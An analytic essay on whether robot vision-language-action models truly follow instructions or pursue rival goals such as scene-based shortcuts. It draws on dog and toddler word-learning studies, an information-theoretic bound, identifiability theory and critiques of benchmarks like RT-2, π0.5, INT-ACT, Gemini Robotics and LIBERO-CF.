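Imagine a robot that follows the instruction when every object is familiar, but grabs the unfamiliar object whenever there is one. Its training recordings contain no unfamiliar objects, so its behaviour fits them perfectly. It also passes every test that places one new object among familiar ones and asks for the new one. It would pass even if the tester spoke a language the robot had never encountered. Repeating the test with 200 more new objects would not reveal the fault, because the tester would have to put two new objects on the table, or ask for a familiar object while a new one is there.

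This robot is hypothetical, but researchers who study how animals and children learn words have faced a very similar problem. *Habits as learning enhancers* describes Rico, a dog that had learned the names of more than 200 items. The experimenters placed an unknown item among seven familiar ones, asked for one or two of the familiar ones, and then used a new word. Rico brought the new item in 7 of 10 sessions. Markman and Abelev objected that Rico might just have been drawn to novelty. According to the same article, later work refuted this by showing that dogs can ignore new items.

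Another explanation is also consistent with that finding. A dog that knows the names of the other toys can rule them out and take the remaining one without learning anything about what the new word means. The experimenters later tested whether Rico had retained the word by putting the item among four known ones and four that Rico had never seen. But *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier* points out that Rico could have passed by remembering that this item had turned up before, or that fetching it had brought a reward.

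Fugazza, Andics and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid learning of object names in dogs*, ran the test that separates these explanations. The two dogs, a border collie called Whisky and a Yorkshire terrier called Vicky Nina, already knew many toys by name. First, the owner used a new word to ask for a new toy that lay among seven familiar ones. Whisky fetched the new toy in all 40 trials. The experimenters then set out only two of the new toys, and the owner asked for one of them by name. Whisky chose correctly in 8 of 20 trials, where guessing would give 10. Vicky Nina chose correctly in 21 of 40 trials in the first task, where guessing would give 5, and in 12 of 20 in the second.

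Both dogs could do the second task when the owner had introduced the toys by playing with them and naming them. Whisky got 17 of 24 right and Vicky Nina 15 of 20. So a dog could score perfectly with one new object and show no detectable knowledge of the new names, even though it could learn such names in other circumstances. The team also gave the choice test to 20 ordinary family dogs after the same kind of play. These dogs averaged 49.8%, and many of them picked the same toy every time, which scored exactly 50% because the owner asked for each toy equally often.

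Research on toddlers has the same difficulty. When young children hear a new word, they tend to apply it to an object whose name they don't know. In the standard experiment, that object is almost always also the newest, which Mather (2013) calls a "fundamental confound" in *Bootstrapping the early lexicon*. In some studies, two-year-olds chose the most novel object even when it was an unusual example of a kind they could already name. Novelty may not be the whole explanation, because infants linked a new word to a new object faster when an object with a known name was also present.

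A VLA's web data usually includes both the word and the object, so it needs to rely on elimination less than Whisky did. But if a test places one new object among familiar ones, a robot that follows the word and a robot that picks whatever is new will get the same score. The test can still rule out the goal of always reaching for an object handled in training, because a robot with that goal would fail.

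### When the scene predicts the instruction

Episodes that distinguish the two goals can be just as scarce in the training recordings. If a kitchen appears only with the instruction "open the drawer", a network can predict the right movements there without using the instruction. Choosing the task from how the scene looks is called a visual shortcut. Information theory gives a limit on how much this shortcut can increase the training loss.

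Let $a$ be the action, $\ell$ the instruction and $v$ the camera image. The conditional entropy $H(\ell\mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction remains once one has seen the image. The conditional mutual information $I(a;\ell\mid v)$ measures how much action and instruction reveal about each other, beyond what the image already reveals. One can write it in two ways:

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid a,v)\qquad\qquad I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)$$

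An instruction cannot have negative entropy, so the first equation gives

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The second equation applies to training because imitation training minimises the average negative log probability of the demonstrator's actions. The lowest value a network can reach is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ with both image and instruction, and $H(a\mid v)$ with the image alone. The difference is $I(a;\ell\mid v)$, so ignoring the instruction raises this minimum by at most $H(\ell\mid v)$. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derive the result in this form in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*.

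For a single scene, the limit depends only on the mix of instructions that the demonstrators received there:

| Instructions recorded in the scene | Most that ignoring them can cost, in bits |
|---|---|
| Always the same one | 0 |
| Two, in a ratio of 98 to 2 | 0.14 |
| Two, in a ratio of 90 to 10 | 0.47 |
| Two, equally often | 1 |
| Ten, equally often | 3.32 |

The 0.14 in the second row comes from −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02. For a network that also sees the episode's history, this limit applies to the whole episode rather than to each step, because the first part of a reach reveals which task is under way. A robot that always carries out the usual task in this scene is right 98% of the time if the tester keeps the same mix of instructions, but only half the time if the tester gives the two instructions equally often.

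Xu and colleagues argue that most robot datasets are near the top of this table. Each recording contains many images but only one instruction, and images from recordings with different instructions rarely look alike. In their example, a visible drawer suggests that the task is to open or close it. Those two options alone would leave up to one bit of uncertainty, but the image usually also shows whether the drawer is already open.

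*LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026), which uses the same bound, measures how often a robot succeeds without instructions. It trains a VLA once normally and once with the instructions masked, then compares their success rates on simulated tasks. One set came from RoboCasa, a benchmark of household jobs, and the rest from LIBERO.

| Simulated tasks | Trained with instructions (%) | Trained without instructions (%) |
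|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

On LIBERO-Object, the version that never received an instruction did slightly better than the version that did, so a high score there is no evidence that a robot follows instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, the version without instructions did about as well as picking a task at random.

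These tests use familiar tasks, and in some tests of generalization, episodes that distinguish the two goals are not scarce. Lian and colleagues also trained on real-robot recordings and tested in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look different from the recordings. The version without instructions almost never succeeded, while the standard model averaged 55.2%. So a robot that relies on recognising the scene can fail in new surroundings. Black and colleagues set out five objects and put the named one farthest away. This test also works well for ruling out some rival goals, because a robot that always took the nearest object would fail every time.

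### From a cheap shortcut to a learned one

The bound proves that a policy can rely on a visual shortcut with little penalty, but not that training produces such a policy. Xu and colleagues go further and write that the shortcut "causes the final learned model" to depend on the image alone. They argue that a policy that ignores language is simpler, but they do not prove that training tends to produce the simpler policy. Their later paper, *APT* (2026), describes the part of the network that generates movements, which starts from random weights, as gravitating towards visual shortcuts. This is also a conjecture.

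The inequality itself leaves room for the opposite result. A network that uses the instruction can reach a loss at least as low as one that ignores it, and a lower one whenever the instruction adds any information. If training got all the way to the minimum, it would capture even the last 0.14 bits. Lian and colleagues' own figures suggest that training does capture some of this. On two large sets of real-robot recordings, the training loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without. They call these losses comparable, but the second is more than 60% higher, so the network with access to the instructions was evidently making some use of them. (The loss here is a prediction error and not a number of bits, so one can't check it against the bound directly.)

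*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* treats the same problem for training by reward. It calls a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the rival goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the rival goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose that training accepts any policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If scores are scaled from 0 to 1, a policy that is optimal for the rival goal loses at most $\alpha$ on average, even if it fails every distinguishing level. So if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one acceptable policy pursues the rival goal. The paper states that this theorem shows only that such an outcome is possible and does not model which policies training tends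 to favour.

In the paper's experiments, a simulated mouse trained in mazes, and the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%. When the rival goal was to go to the corner where the cheese usually lay, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. The same was true of a task with keys and chests. When the rival goal was to go to a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to produce the right goal. In CoinRun, 2% had made a large difference. The penalty for pursuing the wrong goal was small in all of these cases, but it did not determine whether the network learned that goal.

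### Pretraining as a reason to expect the intended goal

Pretraining may make a VLA far more likely to learn "do what the instruction says" than "take the usual fruit", even if both goals fit the recordings. A defender of the usual tests could therefore accept that several goals fit the data but deny that they are equally likely.

Before any test, a developer may reasonably believe, because of pretraining, that the intended goal is 20 times as likely as the rival. If both goals make success equally likely in ordinary tests, forty successes leave the odds at 20 to 1. The developer may be right to be confident, but that confidence comes from what they know about pretraining, not from the successes.

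To study how much early training shapes later goals, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small networks to find objects in mazes. Twelve learned to find a single object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 then trained on a second object as well. Brown and Young then placed each network in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, across 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. The networks' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training had taught them to choose between objects. In about 90% of cases, a single score for each object correctly predicted which object in an unseen pair a network would favour.

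Through the second stage, a network continued to favour the colour and shape of its first object, even when the second object shared neither. If the two objects shared a feature, the network's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned much less about the new one. This supports the idea that pretraining can have a lasting effect on what a robot pursues. But the early goals persisted because training had rewarded them, whether or not anyone would want them later. VLA pretraining mostly rewards predicting text, so the comparison gives only modest support to the hope that such pretraining teaches the goal of carrying out instructions with an arm.

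### Simplicity

Another reply to the claim that training leaves several goals open is that the intended goal is simpler than the alternatives. "Put the named object in the named place" is one short rule. A robot without it would need a list that assigns a task to every scene in its training data, and that list grows with the data. If training favours short rules, a robot trained on varied enough data should end up following instructions.

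This argument has some merit, particularly for large and varied datasets, but people on both sides appeal to simplicity. Xu and colleagues expect the visual shortcut to win because it ignores one of its inputs and is therefore simpler. It is also hard to predict which features will be simple for a network to learn. Shape generally had more influence than colour in Brown and Young's mazes, but colour prevailed over shape in the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the yellow gem and the red line.

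Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a more general reason for doubt. They consider an observer who knows exactly what a person does and wants to separate that behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. Many pairs of reward function and planner produce the same behaviour, and the natural remedy is to choose the simplest pair.

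The simplest pairs of reward and planner are absurd. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and uses a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. For any sensible pair, there is also another of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language. They note that someone could design a language that makes the sensible pair the shortest, so part of their argument depends on which languages count as reasonable.

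Their result shows that the simplest of the competing pairs can differ from the one a person would consider sensible, so simplicity cannot replace a test. It does not show that a robot is likely to learn the wrong goal. All of their competing pairs behave identically, whereas a robot that takes the usual fruit will sooner or later take the wrong one.

### Whether the argument would discredit every test

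For any finite set of test episodes, someone can invent a rival goal that would also lead a robot to pass them all, such as "follow instructions until next Tuesday, then throw everything on the floor". The existence of such a rival does not by itself make a test worthless, because if it did, no test could ever support a claim about a robot's goal.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why behaviour can fail to reveal a reward function. The first is that some reward functions describe the same preferences in different ways, as when one counts in cents and the other in dollars, so no experiment can tell them apart or needs to. (A constant reward, which makes all behaviour equally good, also fits any observation.) The second is that two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some situation, but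 the experiment did not include it. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and it can be resolved by another experiment that includes such a situation.

They illustrate this with an agent in a small maze that always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y only when it lies on a shortest path to x. Its behavior in this maze fits both explanations. A maze with different walls shows that the agent does value y, and another shows that it prefers y to x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

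If the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will, few experiments are needed. Amin and Singh start by giving the agent direct choices between pairs of states. One experiment can include many pairs and halve the number of candidates for the best state, so about seven experiments would find the best of 100. The same procedure finds the worst. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst state, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For $d$ states and an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$.

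Other work also supports the view that variety matters more than quantity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that one can't identify a reward from behaviour in a single task, and that rewards leading to the same behaviour in every task differ only in how they are written. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, even though a single environment leaves many rewards possible.

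The argument therefore counts against tests without distinguishing episodes, and testers can improve those tests by adding such episodes. A tester can ignore the goal with the Tuesday clause, because nothing in a robot's training makes it likely. The goals "take the usual object", "take the nearest object" and "do the task that belongs to this scene" are more likely, because ordinary recordings teach a robot these associations. A tester can set up a distinguishing episode for each of them with a few objects and a second instruction.

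The theorems make the favourable assumptions that the agent acts optimally for its reward and that the experimenter knows every possible state. Amin and Singh regard complete control over the environment as unrealistic, and they also tried a version in which the experimenter could only move walls in a 10-by-10 maze. With a single maze, their best estimate of the reward was off by more than 5 for at least one square, when the highest reward was 10. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if nobody knows how rational the agent is, watching it in more environments may not help at all. Their warning matters less if a robot's goal is the outcome it tends to bring about, because two descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every situation then describe the same goal.

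Even without a distinguishing episode, a tester may be able to rule out some behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments work on its current patients. Its developers want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the developers have observed, but would lead the AI to choose opposite treatments for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can still rule out a choice if a certain condition holds. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common before the change, for instance if many earlier patients happened to have that blood pressure without the drug.

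## What published scores on unseen objects measure

Whether a success rate is evidence against a particular rival goal depends on what was new to the robot, what else was in the scene, and what the testers counted as success. The best-known tests differ widely on all three, so a score of 60% can be good evidence about a robot's goal in one test and almost no evidence in another.

### RT-2 in unseen conditions

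In 2023, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials under unseen conditions, while an older model, RT-1, succeeded in 32%. Brohan and colleagues trained both on the same robot recordings, but RT-1 was a much smaller network and did not start from a vision-language model. On familiar tasks the two were about equal, at 91 to 93% for RT-2 and 92% for RT-1.

The 62% is the plain average of six scores. The team built separate versions of RT-2 on two vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E.

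| What was new | RT-1 (%) | RT-2, PaLI-X (%) | RT-2, PaLM-E (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, easier | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| Objects, harder | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| Backgrounds, easier | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| Backgrounds, harder | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| Surroundings, easier | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| Surroundings, harder | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average | 32 | 62 | 62 |

Only the first two rows cover new objects alone. In those rows, RT-2 averaged 66% or 80%, depending on the version, compared with 37% for RT-1. The tests with harder backgrounds also used new objects, many of them the same as in the first two rows. In the new surroundings, a kitchen sink and an office desk, the robot often handled familiar objects such as an apple or a Coke can.

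All 21 instructions in the harder object test have the form "pick X". Brohan and colleagues list the instructions but not the objects beside each target, so we can't tell which other goals would also have led the robot to pick up the target. If each target was the only new object on the table, a robot that picks up whatever is new would get a perfect score.

RT-1's scores suggest that a robot could pass some of these trials without knowing the object's name. RT-1 had no web pretraining from which to learn what "egg separator" means, yet it did better on the harder objects (43%) than on the easier ones (31%). Six of the ten easier instructions have the form "move X near Y", which requires the robot to get two objects right instead of the one in "pick X". RT-1 may also have used the colours in names such as "green cup", since its recordings included colour words.

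The test was also small, with Brohan and colleagues running each instruction between one and five times. Every model's percentage on the harder objects matches a whole number of successes out of 21, which suggests one trial per object. If so, the PaLI-X version would have picked up 13 objects and RT-1 nine, a difference that could easily be luck. The PaLM-E version would have picked up 16, which is harder to attribute to luck.

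A comparison of three copies of a 5-billion-parameter RT-2 gives better evidence that pretraining helped. The copy trained from scratch picked up none of the easier objects and 10% of the harder ones. A second copy, which started from the pretrained vision-language model and then trained only on robot data, reached 24% and 38%. A third started from the same model but trained on both robot and web data, and it reached 60% and 38%. All three used the same robot recordings, so pretraining made a large difference to success on unseen objects. Pretraining could have helped by linking words to objects, or simply by giving the network better vision, which would also help a robot that grabbed whatever was new.

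### When the words decide where the object goes

Brohan and colleagues also tested the robots on symbols, reasoning and recognising people. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 scored 60% and RT-1 17%. The instructions included "move coke can near 3", "move apple to cup with same color" and "move coke can to person with glasses". The robot recordings contained the movements but no such requests. The team ran each instruction five times and tested the models one after another in identical conditions.

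These scores are more informative about goals because the words determine where the object should go. In one group of trials, the robot had to move a Coke can near an X, a 3 or a Y. If all three symbols were on the table together, as the grouping suggests, a robot that always took the can to the same symbol would succeed one time in three. RT-1 succeeded in 27% of these trials, close to that rate, while RT-2 succeeded in 93%, or 14 out of 15.

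The two versions of RT-2 both averaged 62% in unseen conditions, but in this evaluation the PaLM-E version scored only 40%. On symbols alone, it scored 36% and the other version scored 82%. The average for unseen conditions therefore poorly predicted how reliably an instruction would determine what the robot did.

A low score on these tests can still have more than one cause. The PaLM-E version may have failed to recognise the symbols, or it may have recognised them but not used them to guide the arm. It did better than the other version on instructions involving arithmetic, such as moving a banana "near the sum of two plus one", which Brohan and colleagues attribute to its pretraining data. A high score is easier to interpret, because the robot needs both to recognise the symbols and to connect the words to its movement.

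Even the high scores do not rule out some other goals the robot may have learned. OpenVLA tended to carry out whichever task the instruction named, even when the instruction said not to. A robot that does this could pass all of these tests, because none of the instructions forbids a task.

### The rolling pen and the off-centre banana

A success rate can also understate how well a robot follows instructions. Brohan and colleagues trained a small version of RT-2, with 3 billion parameters, to push blocks around a table. In simulation it succeeded in 90% of tasks, compared with 74% for RT-1. They then gave the same model real objects it had never pushed.

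In one trial the arm went to the correct object, a pen, and the pen rolled off the table. In another it went to a banana but touched it far from its centre of mass, so it could not control where the banana went. Both are execution failures. The robot had trained on a small set of blocks, which behave quite differently when pushed. These two illustrated examples don't show how often such failures occur.

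### Choosing the object and completing the task

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in two kitchens new to the robot and reported two scores. The language following rate counts only whether the robot chose the named object out of five, while the other score is the rate of completed tasks. In one kitchen, the robot was told to put scissors, tongs, a can opener, a wooden serving spoon or a small mustard container in a drawer. In the other, it was told to put items such as a cup or a cutting board in the sink.

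The version with unseen categories rules out more alternative explanations than most tests of this kind, because all five objects were unfamiliar, including the funnel and the safety goggles. A robot that grabs whatever is new would have to guess among them. A robot that takes the farthest object would pass every trial, since the team always put the target farthest away, but it seems unlikely to learn that rule from household recordings.

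However, each scene had only one destination, the drawer in one and the sink in the other, so a robot that ignored the destination in the instruction could still score 100%. RT-2's test with the Coke can kept the object the same and varied the destination.

Black and colleagues then trained models on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, adjusting the amount of training so that each model learned from the same number of distinct samples. With more locations, the robots selected the named object and completed the task more often. Performance improved faster for familiar categories than for unseen ones. Because the number of samples was constant, the gain came from more varied training data. Black and colleagues suggest that each new home adds household items and makes the model more robust in general.

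Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference on long household jobs, such as putting dishes in the sink or making a bed, but the robot did significantly worse when it had to choose among objects from unseen categories. Removing the data from other robots hurt performance on both familiar and unseen categories. These results are roughly what one would expect if web data supplies the meaning of "funnel" and varied robot data teaches the robot to act on the noun it is given.

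How a network learned to produce movements also affected how well it followed instructions. The older π0 selected the named object much less often than π0.5. An improved π0, which also learned to predict movements as strings of symbols, came close to π0.5 without any web data in its robot training. So when one robot follows instructions better than another, the reason may not be that it knows more about objects.

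### What the INT-ACT suite adds

In INT-ACT, a suite of simulated tasks, Fang and colleagues scored a robot's "intention" by whether its gripper came close to the right object. When the fine-tuned π0 had to move an unseen object, it nearly always brought the gripper close to it but completed only about half of the tasks.

The other models in the suite show how much the intention score depends on what else is in the scene. All figures are intention scores in per cent:

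| Model | Original tasks | Unseen object to move | Unseen destination | Both unseen | Common sense with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 93.8 | 100 | 84.7 | 38.9 |
| π0, trained only on BridgeV2 robot data | 100 | 91.3 | 99.2 | 91.3 | 55.0 |
| Magma | 96.5 | 96.5 | 90.3 | 94.1 | 55.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 100 | 100 | 42.5 | 17.7 | 50.8 |
| Octo Base | 74.7 | 35.1 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 16.1 |

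Octo, the only model in the table not built on a vision-language model, fell from 74.7% to 35.1% when the object to move was unseen, while the other models' scores barely changed. This is further evidence of semantic transfer, although Octo also started from a lower score.

SpatialVLA reached for unseen objects every time when the destination was familiar. When the destination was unfamiliar, such as a wheel or a keyboard, it came close to the familiar object it was supposed to move in only 42.5% of episodes. When both were unfamiliar, it did so in 17.7%. A robot would behave this way if it picked its target by ruling out the familiar destination, or if it performed worse in unfamiliar scenes generally. SpatialVLA's perfect score on unseen objects is therefore weak evidence that it was responding to their names. Magma and the two versions of π0 do not show this pattern.

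The completion scores also depend heavily on which objects the testers chose. The fine-tuned π0 completed slightly more tasks with unseen objects (49.3%) than with the original ones (47.6%). Fang and colleagues found that grasping depended more on the particular object than on whether it was familiar. The models generally grasped a Coke can more reliably than a carrot, although carrots are common in BridgeV2, the robot recordings used for fine-tuning, and the can never appears there. A tester who includes many shapes that are easy to grasp can therefore get a high score on unseen objects without any improvement in the robot.

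In a case study, Fang and colleagues recorded how often robots moved the wrong object. The robots almost never did so when asked for the carrot by name with a spoon and a towel nearby, or when the instruction called it "rabbit's favorite vegetable" and nothing else was in the way. Wrong attempts rose sharply when the scene also contained a toy rabbit and an aubergine, especially for the fine-tuned π0.

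One rival goal that would explain this is "reach for an object the instruction mentions", which usually leads to the right object but here leads to the rabbit. Adding a prohibition such as "not the towel" had a similar effect, lowering the fine-tuned π0's intention score from 95.9% to 71.9%. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation, because π0's underlying vision-language model showed considerable understanding of similar instructions when the team posed them as questions. However, that knowledge may have been lost in robot training, as the team believes.

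### Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives five progress scores for the model, where 1 means full completion. The definitions come from the Gemini Robotics Team's 2025 technical report of the same name.

| Kind of test | What changes | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Nothing beyond ordinary variation | 0.83 |
| Visual | Background, lighting, textures, distracting objects | 0.81 |
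| Instruction | Phrasing, typing errors, language, level of detail | 0.76 |
| Task | A new task in a new environment | 0.70 |
| Action | Starting conditions, object shapes, combinations of movements | 0.54 |

Visual changes barely lowered the robot's score. But a new tablecloth does not change the task, so a robot that always performs the usual task for a scene would also keep its score.

The "instruction generalization" test mostly measures whether the robot can handle different wordings of the same request, although its name suggests different requests. Examples from the technical report include "quitar la cinta" (Spanish for "remove the tape") and "Hong the eadphones to te wal". A robot that ignored language would pass if each scene came with only one task. But one of the robots worked at a bench with eight familiar tasks, including taking down a roll of tape, a spirit level, a wrench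 and a red pen, so it needed some information from the words to choose among them.

The task score is the closest of the five to a test of goals. It covers 12 tasks with new instructions, objects and starting conditions. But some of its rubrics give generous partial credit. When the instruction is to put a bottle in the leftmost compartment of a folder rack, the robot gets 1 point for that compartment and 0.75 for any other. A robot with the rival goal "put the bottle in the rack" would therefore score at least 0.75 if its movements were reliable, above the 0.70 average across all 12 tasks. Other rubrics are stricter about which object the robot picks up. A robot told to put a particular snack in a plastic box gets no points if it picks up something else.

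Under one published rubric, the robot gets full marks for removing the power plug, although the instruction, in Spanish, was to disconnect the orange network cable. Someone presumably copied the text from another task.

The technical report also describes behaviour that fits goal pursuit better than a fixed routine. A humanoid was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped out of its right hand and landed near its left. The model's next written thought was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. A robot replaying fixed movements would not have adjusted. The episode doesn't show whether the robot was packing what it had been told to pack or everything within reach, since either goal would lead it to recover the bottle.

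For longer jobs, Google DeepMind pairs the VLA with a reasoning model that plans the steps. The technical report breaks down this system's failures by cause. The overall failure rate was 22%: 9% from wrong plans or instructions, 4% from ending a step too early or too late, and 9% from the VLA not completing a step. The last category counts reaching for the wrong object and dropping the right one together.

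The figures for Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, are grouped by physical skill, not by what was new to the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software company's blog post about the launch, lists eleven success rates from Google DeepMind. They include 76.3% for picking things up from a shelf, 45.7% for picking them up from the floor, and 74.2% for general picking and placing with grippers. The robot succeeded in 92% of trials at unscrewing a light bulb but in only 36% at screwing one in. These numbers show where the robot's motor skill is strong and weak, but they can't be compared with the 0.70 for new tasks.

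Google DeepMind's claims about the new model go further than these figures. Parada writes that the combined system can "generalize to novel situations and goals", and the product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, says the model can complete tasks it was not trained on. Neither gives a success rate for such tasks.

The model card for the smaller on-device version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), says the company assessed generalization to new scenes, instructions and actions, but the results it reports are about adapting to new robots. With more training time per task, success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another. The card lists limited generalization to tasks outside the training distribution as a known weakness.

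Another figure that Utomo collects gives a rough idea of how much is lost between an instruction and its result. The planning model for Gemini Robotics 2 can direct either a VLA or a person operating the robot by remote control. The system succeeded 60.0% of the time with the VLA and 74.0% of the time with the person. The 14-point gap combines the VLA's errors in interpreting instructions with its errors in movement. Utomo points out that the person can also fill in what an instruction leaves out.

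### How new is "unseen"?

π0.7, released in April 2026, scored 60 to 80% on tasks that Ai and colleagues classed as unseen. They acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether a task really is unseen. A model with very broad training data may have met most of a "new" task under another name, or met the same movements with a different object.

Fang and colleagues could not check what was in π0's private pretraining data, so in INT-ACT "unseen" means absent from BridgeV2. They argue that this definition is the one that matters to someone fine-tuning a robot for a particular job. Brohan and colleagues note that PaLM-E's original training data included pictures from robot planning tasks that may resemble some of RT-2's test scenes, but none of the arm movements.

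This is a serious problem for a claim about generalization, because success on a task the robot has already practised does not show that it can generalize. It matters less for a claim about goals, because an episode in which the intended goal and another goal lead to different behaviour can reveal a wrong goal even if every object in it is familiar. The CoinRun network, for example, ran past a coin after collecting coins in 100,000 levels.

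### Kinds of novelty and the rival goals they test

In 2025, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues published ★-Gen, a taxonomy of the ways a robot's test can differ from its training. A change is visual if it alters the camera image, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if it alters the movements the robot must make. A single test can combine several of these changes.

Which rival goals a test can detect depends on which combination of the picture, the instruction and the correct movements it changes. If only the picture or only the wording changes, the correct movements stay the same, and a robot can pass by repeating the movements it already makes. A new object usually changes both the picture and the instruction, so it is unclear which of the two guided the robot. A tester can separate them by keeping the picture the same and changing the instruction so that it calls for different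 movements. RT-2's symbol test and π0.5's five-object test come closest to this.

| Score | A rival goal that would do badly | A rival goal that could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, unseen objects | Pick up only things handled in training | Pick up whatever is new |
| RT-2, symbols | Always take the can to the same place | Do whatever task the words name, even if forbidden |
| π0.5, unseen categories | Take the nearest object, or any new one | Put the named object in the drawer, wherever it was meant to go |
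| INT-ACT, unseen object to move | Reach only for things handled in training | Reach for whatever isn't the plate |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5, instruction | Respond only to the exact wording used in training | Do the usual task for the scene, if there is only one |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5, new tasks | Repeat a task from training | Put the bottle in any compartment |
| π0.7, unseen tasks | Repeat a task from training | Do whatever the objects in view suggest |

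Few of these tests give an instruction that conflicts with a habit the robot learned in training. A robot has no usual task for a kitchen or a funnel it has never seen, so it can follow the instruction without giving up anything training taught it to do there. Ai and colleagues did include some tasks that reverse what π0.7's recordings usually show, but the robot did not have to overcome such a habit to reach 60 to 80%.

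## Tests that change the instruction and keep the scene

When every demonstration in a scene shows the same task, researchers can test whether a robot trained on them follows instructions by keeping the scene unchanged and asking for a different task. Suppose that in one arrangement of groceries, every demonstration put the alphabet soup in the basket. The tester puts each item where it stood in training and tells the robot to put the tomato sauce in the basket. This is a counterfactual instruction, meaning a feasible instruction given in a scene that training had paired with another task. The camera image matches the one from the soup demonstrations, so only the instruction identifies the sauce as the target.

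The tester also has to record what the robot does when it fails. A robot that reaches for the sauce and drops it was trying to achieve the right outcome, while one that smoothly puts the soup in the basket was competently doing a different task. Every such episode therefore distinguishes the intended goal from the rival goal "do the usual task for this scene".

### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues, who introduced the grounding rate, built a benchmark of this kind called LIBERO-CF. They took the scene layouts of LIBERO and wrote 50 new tasks for them, in four suites:

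- **CF-Spatial** (15 tasks) names objects that were only part of the background in the demonstrations.
- **CF-Object** (10 tasks) names a different object from the usual one.
- **CF-Long** (10 tasks) consists of longer jobs with new targets.
- **CF-OOD** (15 tasks) names objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The picture can't be quite the same as in training here, because the new object has to be in it.

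They tested the publicly released versions of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 that had already gone through fine-tuning on LIBERO. Before changing any instructions, they measured how well the models did on the standard LIBERO tasks with no instruction at all. Success rates in per cent were:

| Model | Input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | With instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
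| | Without | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | With instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| | Without | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | With instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| | Without | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

Lian and colleagues had shown that a network trained without instructions could do well on most of LIBERO. These models were trained with instructions, but two of them could still do half or more of the tasks when tested without them. So these networks had, to a considerable extent, learned the visual shortcut that the data allowed.

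Fang and colleagues then gave the counterfactual instructions, with 50 trials per task. They also tested X-VLA, a smaller model that they had fine-tuned on LIBERO themselves. The averages over the four suites, in per cent of episodes, were:

| Model | Touched the named object | Touched the old training object | Completed the named task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
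| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

The gripper can touch both objects in one episode, so the first two columns may add up to more than 100. The last column is the most informative because clumsiness can't explain its results. π0.5 completed the old task in 60.9% of the episodes in which the instruction asked for something else.

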